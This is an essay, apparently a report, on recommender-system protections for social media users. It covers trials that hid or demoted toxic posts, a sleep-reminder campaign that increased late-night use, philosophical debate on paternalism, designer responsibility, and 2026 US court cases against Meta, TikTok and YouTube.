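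However, participants lost some of this protection because they spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly other social media such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. A company that protects its users may lose them to one that doesn't, and they may see much the same material there.

The fall in engagement doesn't show that the filter made people worse off. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, though doing so took time and earned them nothing. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues then asked how much people would want to be paid to read similar posts in future. They found suggestive evidence that people wanted more for a hateful post than for a similar neutral one. For a post that only contained swearing, there was no real difference, and people found it more entertaining than a cleaner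 version. A filter that relies on one toxicity score therefore removes some posts that people read but dislike, along with others that they enjoy.

### A trial that measured anxiety and depression

Most of these tests measured people's behavior, and few measured their well-being. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, July 2026) reported a trial that used standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. Participants used Facebook, X and Reddit on a computer for six weeks. For 60% of them, an extension hid posts that, by Perspective's estimate, at least a third of people would call toxic. The rest were split between two control groups, one with an unaltered feed and one with a similar number of posts hidden at random.

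Hiding toxic posts worsened people's mental health symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations compared with the control groups, with a margin of error from about 0.05 to 0.25. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression rose by 12 percentage points, and symptoms were still higher after twelve weeks. Hiding posts at random had no effect, so the harm did not come just from seeing fewer posts or an oddly edited feed.

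The researchers think people became lonelier. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations among those who answered questions about it. The increase was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from friends and other ordinary users, and largest for those who mainly used X or Facebook. Loneliness barely rose among people who mainly used Reddit, where they mostly follow topics instead of people they know. Hiding a rude post from someone the user knows also hides news of that person. Most of the hidden political posts also took the user's own side, so people may have felt that fewer others shared their views.

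This surprising result comes from one fairly small trial and needs replication. Of the 1,394 people who enrolled, the main analysis covers only the 664 who used the extension and completed the survey after six weeks, although the filter doesn't seem to have affected who dropped out. The participants were American adults who chose to install an extension, and the hidden material was rude or hostile, which is very different from posts encouraging self-harm or starvation. The result therefore doesn't show that a depressed teenager needs to see such posts.

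The trial still casts serious doubt on the assumption that removing unpleasant content must help the person who would have seen it. The classifier predicts what strangers would find offensive, which is not the same as what harms a particular reader. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest, but did not test, putting a warning label on toxic posts and letting users decide whether to open them, or treating posts from friends more leniently than posts from celebrities and organisations.

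### Changing the order

Moving posts down the feed seems to have milder effects than hiding them. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking made readers angrier, and Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested whether a different order would calm them in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). Their study, published in *Science* in 2025, ran on X for ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for political violence, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. After three days without changes, a browser extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

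In surveys shown in the feed, people who saw fewer of these posts were 5 points less angry and nearly 4 points less sad on a 100-point scale. Those who saw more of them became angrier and sadder by similar amounts. The first group also felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale. But when people reported their emotions over the past week at the end of the study, neither group differed significantly from its control group. The posts evidently upset people, but the feeling seems to have passed quickly.

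Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement and took this to mean that any effect would be small. That conclusion is less certain given their figures. People shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reshared 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. These drops of about a sixth and more than a third may be due to chance, but a company would notice losing a third of its reshares.

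The trial by Stray and colleagues was much larger and longer. They assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, X and Reddit, for up to six months around the 2024 US election. One alternative moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion or curiosity, and a second also moved toxic posts down. Two others replaced some political posts, one with posts that defied stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans and the other with posts likely to interest both sides. The fifth added reliable news.

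On average, the alternative rankings reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes. X's own ranking was evidently not maximizing the time these users spent there. Since the same changes affected services differently, there seems to be no general rate at which protection reduces engagement.

Users rated their recent experiences on social media slightly lower, by 0.04 standard deviations, mostly because of the added news and the posts that defied stereotypes. The feed that moved toxic posts down had no significant effect on these ratings, and none of the feeds had a measurable effect on well-being. The trial that hid toxic posts did find harm, but the two results can be reconciled, because only one of the five feeds in this trial demoted toxic posts, and people could still find them. Like the other extension studies, this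 trial couldn't alter what people saw on their phones, where they do most of their scrolling. Only 3,739 participants answered the last survey.

### The sleep-reminder experiment

A protection can also backfire because the recommender learns from it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a campaign on one of China's largest short-video services, which has more than 400 million daily users. The company asked 28 celebrities to record videos of under thirty seconds kindly telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it gave these videos a small ranking boost between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen tenth of its users. The boost ended for each user once one reminder had appeared in their feed.

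The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, use between 1 and 5 a.m. was 14.75% higher in the group with the boost, and total use was 2.18% higher. Only 18% of that group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others, so if the campaign worked only through the reminders, seeing one raised a person's late-night use by about 93%.

The effect also outlasted the campaign. Total use stayed up to 1% higher for six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher after eight. The comparison seems sound, because the campaign made no difference to people who never opened the app at night or to time spent on live broadcasts, which weren't boosted.

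*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* attributes this to the recommender's incomplete information about users' tastes. Suppose it underestimates a user's interest in celebrities. It rarely shows her celebrity videos, so it gets little evidence that could correct the mistake. Then the campaign shows her one at two in the morning, and she watches it. The system treats this view like any other, as evidence of her tastes, and starts to recommend more videos like it. The updated estimate remains after the boost ends, so her feed is harder to stop watching than it was before.

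Changes in the feeds support this account. Games, anime, sport and celebrity videos took a larger share of recommendations, while news, books and farming lost some. The categories that gained most tended to be those that celebrity fans already saw a lot of. If the reminders had just been a novelty, the effect would probably have faded soon after they stopped, and the increase in games would be hard to explain.

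The evidence that use rose is much stronger than the evidence for why it rose. The shifts in recommendations were small. Games rose from 3.9% of the total to about 4.1%, and celebrity videos barely changed from 2%. It isn't obvious that this could keep so many people up. Users also became more likely to watch what the system showed them in almost every category, related to celebrities or not. The researchers attribute this to better choices within each category, but admit that the celebrities may instead have made people like the whole app more. Under the theory, celebrity recommendations should also have changed most for users who had been getting a moderate number of them. The estimates followed that pattern, but the differences between groups were within the margin of error.

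The experiment did not measure users' welfare, such as how they slept or whether they were glad to have stayed up. Some may have found videos they enjoyed, and the researchers describe the outcome as a better match between users and content. The campaign may even have been a success by the standards of predictive accuracy, but it was meant to get people to bed, and late-night use went up.

### Protections that train the recommender

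If the proposed mechanism is right, a system trained on engagement also learns what holds users' attention from their responses to protective items. Suppose the service in the earlier example shows the teenager a video about recovering from an eating disorder, and she watches it twice. A model that predicts watching may then recommend more videos about eating disorders, including some that a filter would miss. Engineers could avoid this by leaving responses to protective items out of the training data, or by putting reminders on a plain screen outside the feed. They would also need to follow users for weeks after a campaign, since a short test would miss any later change in the feed.

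A filter works differently, because people can't respond to what they don't see. In both trials that hid toxic posts, Facebook and the other services kept supplying treated users with about as much toxic material as everyone else, and the extension had to keep removing it. Six weeks of filtering had no detectable effect on what the recommenders left out. A company's own filter might have more influence, since its model would learn from the filtered feed, but the sleep-reminder study leaves open what happens when a service demotes harmful content instead of promoting something helpful.

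Changing the objective would address the problem more directly than adding reminders. The short-video service scored videos by predicted viewing time, likes and shares, weighted according to its business goals. Learning that a user likes celebrities was harmless in itself, but the system used this information to keep her watching because its score didn't account for lost sleep. With a penalty for viewing in the early hours, it could have shown her the same celebrities at lunchtime, though the company would have had to decide how much viewing to give up.

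## Who may decide what is harmful?

Every protection depends on somebody's judgement of what is bad for the user, and proof that a protection works doesn't give anyone the right to impose it. The short-video service that sent sleep reminders, for example, had decided that its users should go to sleep. Many of them might have agreed, but they hadn't asked for the reminders.

Stray and colleagues describe someone with an inferred eating disorder who asks for dieting videos. The case is hard because the user's wishes are clear. They distinguish control over a recommender from agency, by which they mean control over the rest of one's life. Playing the videos gives the person control over the recommender, but may reduce their agency if the illness gets worse.

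### Mill and the unsafe bridge

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) for the harm principle, which says that society may use force or social pressure against an adult only to prevent harm to other people. Dworkin points out in *Paternalism* (1971) that the principle contains two claims, that preventing harm to others can justify force and that a person's own good never can. Almost everyone accepts the first claim. The dispute over dieting videos is about the second, because the person mainly at risk is the viewer.

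Mill thought a person's own good was an excellent ground for reasoning with them, persuading them or pleading with them. A service that showed a warning and a helpline number before playing a dieting video would stay within his limits.

In *On Liberty*, Mill gives the example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, anyone may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is merely risky, only he can judge whether crossing is worth it, and others should only warn him. Mill makes exceptions for children, the delirious and anyone too excited or absorbed to think clearly.

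A dieting video is more like a risky bridge than a collapsing one. The exception for absorbed people might still cover someone who has been scrolling for two hours, but that would leave very little of the principle, because successful feeds absorb people.

### Was the choice voluntary enough?

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg tried to work out which choices deserve the protection that Mill gave to adults. Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains Feinberg's distinction between soft and hard paternalism. A soft paternalist interferes with a self-harming choice only when it isn't really voluntary, while a hard paternalist will also override a competent adult's fully voluntary choice. Feinberg accepted soft paternalism and rejected hard paternalism, at least in criminal law, his subject. He was willing to let a government tax cigarettes to discourage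 smoking, so he might have tolerated a good deal of paternalism from a company that only reorders a feed.

A choice can fall short of being voluntary because of coercion, a factual mistake, bad reasoning, haste or an emotional state that prevents clear thought. Feinberg required a choice to be more voluntary when it risked severe or hard-to-reverse harm. Almost any decision to watch a football video is therefore voluntary enough. A request for tips on living on 500 calories a day has to meet a much higher standard, and a request from someone whose illness makes them see a thin body as fat may well not meet it.

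*Mill versus Paternalism* quotes a passage in which Feinberg also allows a brief intervention to find out whether a person is acting voluntarily. A service could pause before a dieting video, explain its concern and ask whether the person wants to go on. It would learn little from the answer, because tapping "continue" takes no thought, but the pause might help someone who had been scrolling on impulse.

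Feinberg's view is awkward for anyone who treats regret as a sign of harm. Arneson imagines young people who take up smoking because it suits their image of themselves, knowing that older smokers tend to regret it. Feinberg would let them smoke, because the choice belongs to the present self. By the same reasoning, if users say in a survey that they regret last month's viewing, that doesn't entitle a company to overrule what they want today.

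Arneson thinks this position is too absolute. A seat-belt law and a theocracy that controls people's whole lives both restrict people for their own good, but the seat-belt law restricts them only slightly. He calls it fanaticism to forbid every such interference, even a slight one that would do a lot of good. That seems right about a single video, since an adult who never sees one extreme-dieting clip loses very little. But a filter works on every item, every day, and many slight interferences can add up to a large one that the user never notices.

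### Defaults and people's own judgement

Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, argue that a planner cannot avoid influencing people's choices. Their example is a cafeteria director who discovers that the order of the food affects what people take. She can arrange it to make customers better off, at random, or to make them as fat as possible. She has to pick some order, and nobody would recommend the last two options. Thaler and Sunstein call her choice paternalistic if she aims to improve people's lives by influencing what they choose, and libertarian if people can still choose something else.

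Defaults can strongly affect people's choices. In one study that Thaler and Sunstein cite, the share of new employees who joined a pension plan rose from 49% to 86% when the employer enrolled them automatically and let them opt out. A company therefore can't find the best default just by watching what people choose. Thaler and Sunstein suggest copying what most people would choose if they had to decide, making everyone decide, or picking the default that fewest people opt out of. Counting opt-outs would work badly for a feed, since people don't opt out of a setting they have never heard of. Asking new users whether they want dieting videos would at least give them a say.

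Thaler and Sunstein wrote that they wanted to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, argues that they use this phrase in two ways. In some cases, it refers to a preference that people admit to but fail to act on. Thaler's dinner guests, for example, thanked him for taking away a bowl of cashew nuts they were devouring. In others, it refers to what people would choose with full information, perfect reasoning and complete self-control. An expert then has to work out what this imaginary person would want, and may substitute their own opinion.

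Sugden imagines Jane, who is overweight and keeps choosing cake over fruit. She might say she can't resist it. But she might also say she loves cake and doesn't care about living to a great age, that expert advice keeps changing, or that her fat grandparents lived long lives. An expert may think these are bad reasons, but Jane isn't asking for help. Sugden guesses that few people would blame their diet on weak self-control, though he has no survey to support this. He argues here only that people who practise paternalism should admit it and defend it, not that paternalism is wrong.

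Sunstein (2018) replies that there is plenty of evidence that people in numerous nations, including the United States, want nudges towards healthy lifestyles. This is a fair response to Sugden's guesswork. However, people can support a policy without wanting it for themselves, and Jane's neighbours may want the cafeteria to hide cake from her but not from them. For harder cases, Sunstein suggests looking at what informed people select when they choose actively. With dieting videos, a company might ask people who have recovered from an eating disorder what they would have wanted.

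### Is leaving a video out paternalism?

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002), Dworkin calls an act paternalistic when it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, and only because the actor believes it will be good for that person. An omission can also be paternalistic, so a company can't rebut a charge of paternalism just by saying that it did nothing.

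Leaving a video out of a feed is less clearly an interference with anyone's liberty. Dworkin leaves open whether a wife limits her possibly suicidal husband's liberty by hiding her sleeping pills from him. Not recommending a video seems milder, because the user could still find it. Thaler and Sunstein discuss a closer parallel, in which a cafeteria moves its desserts to a separate place, so diners have to get up for them after the meal. They accept this as long as the desserts aren't hard to find.

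The philosopher Marius Bartmann doubts that recommenders leave people's options intact. In a chapter of Genovesi, Kaesling and Robbins's *Recommender Systems* (2023), he argues that a nudge rearranges existing options, whereas a recommender creates the set of options by showing only some of what exists. Users could in theory look through the rest, but there is far too much of it.

How much a filter restricts someone seems to depend largely on whether she knows what to look for. An adult who wants dieting videos can search for them, so leaving them out of her feed barely restricts her. But someone who has never heard of a recovery group can't search for it, so a filter that drops it by mistake takes away an option she might have wanted.

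Secrecy makes the interference worse. Dworkin counts lying, and withholding information that a person has a right to, as clear interferences with liberty. A company comes close to lying when its search page shows "no results" for content it has hidden, but not when its feed omits a video nobody asked for. Whether the company is being paternalistic in Dworkin's sense also depends on its motive. If it drops dieting videos only to please advertisers, it isn't, although it limits the user's options just as much.

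### When the person asks for dieting videos

None of these writers discusses the case Stray and colleagues pose. The table shows what these writers' views seem to imply for three people who ask for dieting videos.

| View | Adult | Child | Adult who earlier asked for protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | Warn, then play them | Protect the child | Warn, then follow the present wish |
| Feinberg | Refuse only if the choice isn't voluntary enough | Protect the child | The earlier choice may be binding |
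| Thaler and Sunstein | Leave them out of the feed but easy to find | Leave them out of the feed | Keep the protection on, with a way to end it |
| Sugden | Supply what the adult wants now | Leave it to a real guardian | Usually follow the present wish |

For an adult, Feinberg's answer depends on how far the illness undermines the choice, which a recommender can't easily judge. Suppose 3% of users have an eating disorder, and the system detects 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 users, it flags 24 who have the disorder and about 49 who don't, so it would refuse content to about two people without the disorder for each person with it. Stray and colleagues also observe that privacy is a reason not to infer a disease at all, even though early information might help the person.

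A service can play a video an adult asks for, with a warning and an offer of help, without treating the request as a reason to recommend similar videos for the next month. This fits both Mill's view and Thaler and Sunstein's. A soft paternalist might still want the service to refuse the most dangerous material, such as instructions for purging, because so few people who ask for it are likely to be choosing freely.

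Nearly everyone accepts that adults may protect a child, but they disagree about which adults, and until what age. Mill left the age to the law. In October 2025 Instagram began to put users under 18 into a content setting modelled on PG-13 films, and they need a parent's permission to leave it. Letting parents decide is usually reasonable, though a parent who praises a child for every kilo lost is a poor judge of whether dieting videos are harmful. A 17-year-old also has a much stronger claim to choose than a nine-year-old.

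An adult who earlier asked for protection resembles Odysseus, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later commands because he knew the Sirens' song would enchant him. UNCG's *Vice, Crime, and American Law*, a set of American university course notes, presents the Odysseus example as Dworkin's strong case for paternalism. Someone recovering from an eating disorder could tell a service to block dieting videos even if she later asks for them. If the company then refuses her request, it is enforcing her judgement rather than its own. Feinberg's view allows this refusal because people can voluntarily limit their own future choices.

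Sugden, in *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, is more reluctant to let others decide what is harmful. He wants people to be able to satisfy whatever preferences they turn out to have, and he counts a person's future preferences as her own even if she would rather not have them. He notes that firms in a competitive market will sell people both ways to restrain themselves and ways to escape the restraint. He concedes that some people want outside help to resist passing impulses to consume harmful and addictive products, but he regards these cases as exceptional.

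The earlier self isn't always the healthier one, either. Someone with anorexia might ask a service to block every recipe and every account about recovery, then want them back after treatment. A delay in switching off filters would handle both situations fairly well. A three-day wait, for example, would outlast a bad evening but wouldn't stop someone who has really changed her mind.

### The user's own settings

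If adults set their own filters, nobody else has to judge what is good for them. Milano and colleagues have three objections to relying on user-set filters. One is that this moves responsibility from the company to users, who may be able to adjust everything in theory but can't manage it all in practice. The company can then answer a complaint by pointing to a settings page. Another is that people who understand the technology will protect themselves better than people who don't, and the most vulnerable users are unlikely to be the most skilled.

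Their third objection is that a filter compromises privacy by revealing what distresses its user. Keeping the setting on the user's phone would help, though the company might still notice what the user never watches. Avoiding the filter doesn't guarantee privacy either. Milano and colleagues point out that a system can build a fairly accurate profile of someone who shares little by comparing them with people who share more.

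Many people don't know about the controls they already have. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024), Liu, Wu and Resnick surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube and found that 44% were unaware of the "Not interested" button. Most of those who knew about it had used it to remove unwanted recommendations. The researchers also tested the button with automated accounts that had watched many videos on one topic. The button removed 88% of that topic's videos from the home page but had little effect on the recommendations beside each video.

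Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) found much weaker effects. Among more than 20,000 volunteers, "Not interested" prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations, while telling YouTube not to recommend a channel prevented 43%. The two studies measured unwanted videos differently. The volunteers also had more varied tastes than an automated account with a single interest, so Mozilla's figures may be closer to most people's experience.

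Asking users whether they like a control doesn't show whether it works. Stray and colleagues cite research in which settings that did nothing could still make people more satisfied, and other research in which people didn't notice large effects of settings that worked.

Companies have since introduced controls that are easier to understand. In 2025 TikTok added sliders for how often people see certain topics. That December, Instagram began to show users which topics it had inferred they liked in Reels, its short-video feed, and let them change the list. Threads, Meta's text-based network, launched "Dear Algo" in February 2026. Users start a post with those words and say what they want to see more or less of, and their feed changes for three days. These posts are public, which is fine for a topic like basketball, but someone who asks to see less about weight loss reveals to everyone the kind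 of information that Milano and colleagues feared a company would learn from a user's filter settings.

Controls like these suit people who know what they want to avoid and remember to say so, but they do little for a teenager who wants the dieting videos.

### Communities and companies

A community could set the filter instead, as in the regional design by Souali and colleagues, but every region contains people who reject its norms. Mill warned that self-government in practice means the government "of each by all the rest", and that people tend to want everyone to behave as they would like. A gay teenager in a conservative town may depend on recommendations for videos that his neighbours consider harmful. Mill thought social pressure could be worse than many kinds of political oppression because it is harder to escape, and a regional filter would make escape harder for the teenager by keeping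 those videos out of his recommendations.

People can leave a community they have chosen, which makes its authority easier to accept. On Bluesky, a social network, users can subscribe to feeds and labelling services run by other people and drop them at any time. However, people also choose to join communities that promote anorexia, whose members would probably label a starvation diet as helpful.

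Companies currently make most decisions about what is harmful. They have the most information and can act within seconds, but their claim to authority is weak because users didn't elect them and many companies earn money from the viewing they are supposed to limit. A company that fears bad publicity may also hide too much, including frank discussion of sex or mental illness. Unhappy users can leave, but they may lose their connections to friends who stay.

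A company could make its decisions easier to accept by explaining them. Bartmann argues that people can use a recommendation in their own reasoning only if they understand why they received it. The same seems true of a decision not to recommend something. If a service explained that it keeps certain dieting videos out of feeds because of the risk to people with eating disorders, users could judge that reason and object if it didn't apply to them.

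### China's rules on recommendation

A state can bind every company, and in a democracy voters can remove the people who made the rules. China regulates recommenders without that check. Its provisions on algorithmic recommendation, which took effect on 1 March 2022, include much that Western critics of social media have asked for. Companies may not design algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. They must let users switch off personalised recommendations and choose or delete the labels the system uses to describe them. They also may not push content to minors that could lead them to imitate unsafe behaviour.

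The same provisions require companies to uphold "mainstream values", spread "positive energy", and prominently display content that fits these values on home pages and in lists of popular searches. The Chinese Communist Party ultimately decides which values are mainstream. Services that can influence public opinion must file details of their algorithms with the authorities.

Protection and censorship work the same way here. Officials name a kind of content, and companies change how widely it spreads. A company that has built software to demote videos glamorising starvation can also train it to demote videos that criticise a mayor. The clause on minors also covers behaviour that violates "social morality", a term vague enough to include much that harms nobody.

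State rules on recommenders don't necessarily lead to censorship. Officials can require an off switch without deciding which content is good or bad. To ban addictive design, they have to judge when use becomes excessive, but not which opinions people should see. The risk grows when rules cover what a system may show as well as how it works. This distinction also matters for European, British and American law.

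### Can a recommender stay neutral?

Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria example suggests that a recommender that only predicts doesn't avoid all these problems, even though nobody has to decide what is harmful. Any order in which the cafeteria displays its food affects what people choose. Machidon (2025), in *Beyond Algorethics*, adds that recommenders shape people's experiences as well as reflecting their preferences. If so, a system that follows its users' preferences is partly following its own earlier recommendations.

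However, influencing people isn't the same as being paternalistic. *Why incoherent preferences do not justify paternalism* (Sugden, 2008) rejects the argument that inconsistent preferences make paternalism unavoidable, and holds that markets work on a defensible, non-paternalistic principle. Sugden illustrates this with a story in *Paternalism and entrepreneurship*. On a Friday he plans to spend Saturday on chores, but the sun comes out and he goes to the seaside instead. A café owner there has read the forecast and bought extra crab for people who would come on impulse. The story could serve as a defence of ranking by prediction, because she predicted what he would want better than he did, without acting as his guardian.

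Designers who rank by prediction needn't claim to know what is good for people, which is a good reply to anyone who calls such ranking just another kind of paternalism. But the ranking isn't neutral, because in choosing what to predict, the designer decides which of a person's wishes should count. Sugden openly argues that markets should serve what people want at the moment of choice, even if they had planned something else. A feed that ranks by predicted watching does the same for someone scrolling at two in the morning. The designer could instead have predicted, perhaps just as accurately, what that person would say at breakfast about what they watched.

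Prediction also cannot determine what to do about children. Sugden assumes that children need guardians when he describes paternalism as treating an adult like a child without an invitation. Even if a service leaves all protection to its moderators, somebody must still decide what a 13-year-old may see.

The café comparison is also less convincing when the seller knows that a customer is ill. If the owner knew that crab made one of her regulars seriously ill, correctly predicting that he would eat it wouldn't excuse her for serving it to him before he ordered.

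## Is protection the designer's responsibility?

A feed's designers can say that protecting users is somebody else's job, even if the feed harms some users and a different ranking would harm fewer. If dieting videos harm a teenager, for example, the designers can point out that a stranger made the videos, moderators left them up, the teenager chose to watch them, her parents gave her the phone, and lawmakers allowed all of it.

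Someone can have a duty to prevent harm without being to blame for it. A lifeguard has to help a swimmer with a cramp, even though he didn't cause it. A designer could likewise owe a teenager some protection even if nobody is to blame for her eating disorder.

### Grounds for a designer's duty

A company can foresee harm that nobody else is in a position to see. Suppose a service recommends an extreme-dieting video to 10,000 teenagers, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming to serious harm. The company should expect about ten injuries. If the risks are independent, the chance that there are none is:

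0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.00005

That is a risk of about 1 in 22,000. To a parent, the risk to one child looks negligible, and the uploader sees only a view count. Only the company can work out that the recommendation will almost certainly hurt somebody, though it can't predict whom.

The company also controls the step that brings this video to this teenager. Other people can help, but each of them lacks something.

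| Who | What they could do about the video | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Uploader | Not post it, or add a warning | Doesn't know who will see it |
| Moderator | Remove it for everyone | It may break no rule and do most adults no harm |
| Parent | Talk to her, set limits | Can't see how the feed chooses videos |
| Teenager | Skip it | Her illness may be what draws her to it |
| Lawmaker | Bind every company at once | Acts slowly and can't judge single videos |
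| Ranking designer | Stop recommending it to her | Has only a rough estimate of the risk |

Another argument for holding designers responsible is that they benefit from the system. A company that sells advertising earns money when a teenager keeps watching, and people commonly expect whoever profits from a risky activity to pay for making it safer.

The last ground for holding designers responsible is their knowledge of the harm, and a lawsuit against Meta provides unusually detailed evidence of what the company knew. Judge Bryan Biedscheid reviewed that evidence in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). Meta's researchers reported in August 2022 that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users behaved in ways associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% used it at hours when most people would be asleep.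 According to a 2019 document, teenagers made up 26% of the people whom Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults seeking sexual contact with children. In a June 2023 presentation, Meta acknowledged that "[t]een ranking is especially driven by engagement terms".

A company that knows this much can't plead ignorance. Its duty also has to include making reasonable efforts to find out about harm, because if the duty depended only on what the company already knew, its safest policy would be to stop doing research. A company that looks for harm and publishes what it finds deserves some credit.

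### Other people's choices

The usual argument against holding designers responsible is that other people's free choices, to make a video and to watch it, come between the ranking and the harm. Similarly, we don't normally hold a shopkeeper responsible for everything customers do with the kitchen knives they buy.

The reply has some force for adults, whose right to take risks with their own lives is a separate dispute. It is weaker where the designer predicted the choice and relied on it. In the earlier example, the system put the extreme-dieting video first because it estimated a 0.70 probability that the teenager would watch it. Her watching was the result the ranking was meant to produce, so it can hardly count as an unexpected event that relieves the designer of responsibility.

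Meta argued in New Mexico that many things affect teenagers' mental health and that other companies run similar services. Biedscheid agreed with both points but didn't think they removed Meta's responsibility. He compared the state's teenagers to the "eggshell plaintiff" of injury law, someone unusually easy to hurt, whose vulnerability doesn't reduce a defendant's liability. He also relied on a California lead paint case in which each of several manufacturers was liable for a hazard they had all contributed to. But he reduced the sum Meta had to pay to account for other companies' share of the harm.

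This seems right outside the courtroom too. Parents can share responsibility without reducing the company's. They know far more about their child than any recommender's data shows, and they can notice, for example, that she has stopped eating. But they can act on a danger only if they know about it. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court accepted that teenagers, parents, teachers and Meta all have roles in keeping children safe, but found that Meta had hindered the others by failing to give clear information about the risks.

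Fortune (2026) distinguishes a safety tool that a teenager or parent must find, understand and turn on from a limit built into the product. Most families never change the settings, so a company that offers only optional tools leaves most of them without that protection.

Competition gives companies a better excuse. A service that protects teenagers may lose them to one that doesn't. This happened on a small scale when researchers hid toxic posts and people spent more time on other sites. Lawmakers therefore have good reason to hold all companies to the same rules. Competition excuses a company from measures that would ruin it, but the company is still responsible for taking inexpensive ones and has no excuse for lobbying against a common rule.

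### Who inside the company?

"The designer" is rarely one person. An engineer may improve the prediction of likes without having any say in how much a like counts in the ranking. A product manager sets those weights, an executive sets the manager's targets, and investors judge the executive by growth. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, because so many people contribute to the result that no one seems to have decided on it.

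An individual engineer can fairly say that their authority is limited. At Facebook, the team that demoted posts users considered bad for the world had to weaken the demotion after people opened the site less often. The company can't make that excuse, because it can change its targets. But even engineers who can't choose the objective can measure harm as well as clicks, report the results accurately and refuse to hide them. The presentations that Biedscheid relied on exist because employees did some of this.

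Arturo Bejar, a former senior engineering director at Meta, testified against the company. He told the court that its product is very good at connecting people with their interests, including people whose interest is "little girls". The same ability to match people with their interests can make a recommender both accurate and dangerous.

### Is a ranking speech?

Companies also claim editorial freedom. A newspaper editor may fill the front page with stories that upset readers, and few people want a court to decide whether that choice was good for readers. American law protects this freedom for online services in two ways. The First Amendment limits the government's power over speech, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of what other people post there.

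In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms moderate posts. It sent both cases back to lower courts, but a majority said that a platform makes its own expressive choices when it compiles a feed according to its content standards. The majority did not decide whether this is also true of a feed whose algorithm responds only to how users behave.

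That exception covers something very close to pure ranking by prediction. A company that filters out eating-disorder videos because it disapproves of them has a strong claim to be exercising editorial judgement, stronger than that of a company that shows people whatever they are likely to watch. This is awkward for anyone who defends accuracy by saying it imposes no values, because the less judgement a ranking contains, the less editorial freedom protects it.

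A federal appeals court soon used *Moody* against a platform in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson had died after trying the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok had recommended a video of the challenge on her "For You" page. The court reasoned that if a recommendation is the platform's own expression, Section 230 doesn't cover it, because that law protects companies only from liability for other people's speech. The court let her mother's claims proceed without deciding whether TikTok was liable.

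Other courts disagree. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), another federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred claims that Facebook's algorithm helped radicalise the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. The court treated arranging other people's posts as part of what publishers do. Whether an American company is liable for a recommendation may therefore depend on where someone sues.

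### The verdicts of March 2026

Two juries found against social media companies within two days. On 24 March, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for 75,000 violations of the state's consumer law, at the maximum of $5,000 per violation. That verdict concerned what Meta had told the public about its services, so it has little bearing on what a recommender should aim for.

The next day, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman by designing addictive services, and awarded $6 million in total. In June the companies asked the judge to overturn the verdict, and the judge refused, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). The sum is tiny for companies of this size, but the case mattered more because the jury accepted that a service's design could itself be the fault.

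Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta Should Understand* (2026) disputes that idea. Mike Masnick has little sympathy for Meta, but he argues that "design" is a new label for editorial decisions. He asks readers to imagine an Instagram where every post is a video of paint drying, but the endless scrolling, automatic play and recommendations are unchanged. In his view, nobody would be addicted or harmed, so the harm must come from the content. He quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who calls the line between design and publication "illusory" because these services consist of other people's posts. If any way of arranging posts can be a defect, a small forum that lists the newest first could face a lawsuit too.

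The plaintiffs reply that they are suing over what the company itself did. The New Mexico Department of Justice says it deliberately based its complaint on Meta's conduct in "designing and maintaining its products" and did not treat the company as a publisher. Biedscheid accepted this. Among the cases he cited was *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), about a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast a user was moving, in an app that rewarded users for unspecified achievements. Such a feature can encourage dangerous driving even if nobody else has posted anything.

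The paint example proves less than Masnick thinks. Suppose 1% of viewers stay up past midnight watching paint dry, with or without automatic play. With absorbing videos, 10% stay up if they have to press a button for the next one and 25% if it starts by itself. Most of the harm requires absorbing content, but automatic play still keeps an extra 15 viewers in every hundred awake, which the paint example alone would not show.

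Goldman's objection is much stronger for rankings than for night-time notifications, because putting a dieting video first instead of fourth is a decision about how to present somebody's speech. Unlike a newspaper editor, who chooses one front page for everyone, a recommender uses data about a particular girl to pick her video. That difference seems to matter a great deal morally, but the choice is still editorial.

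### What the New Mexico judge left alone

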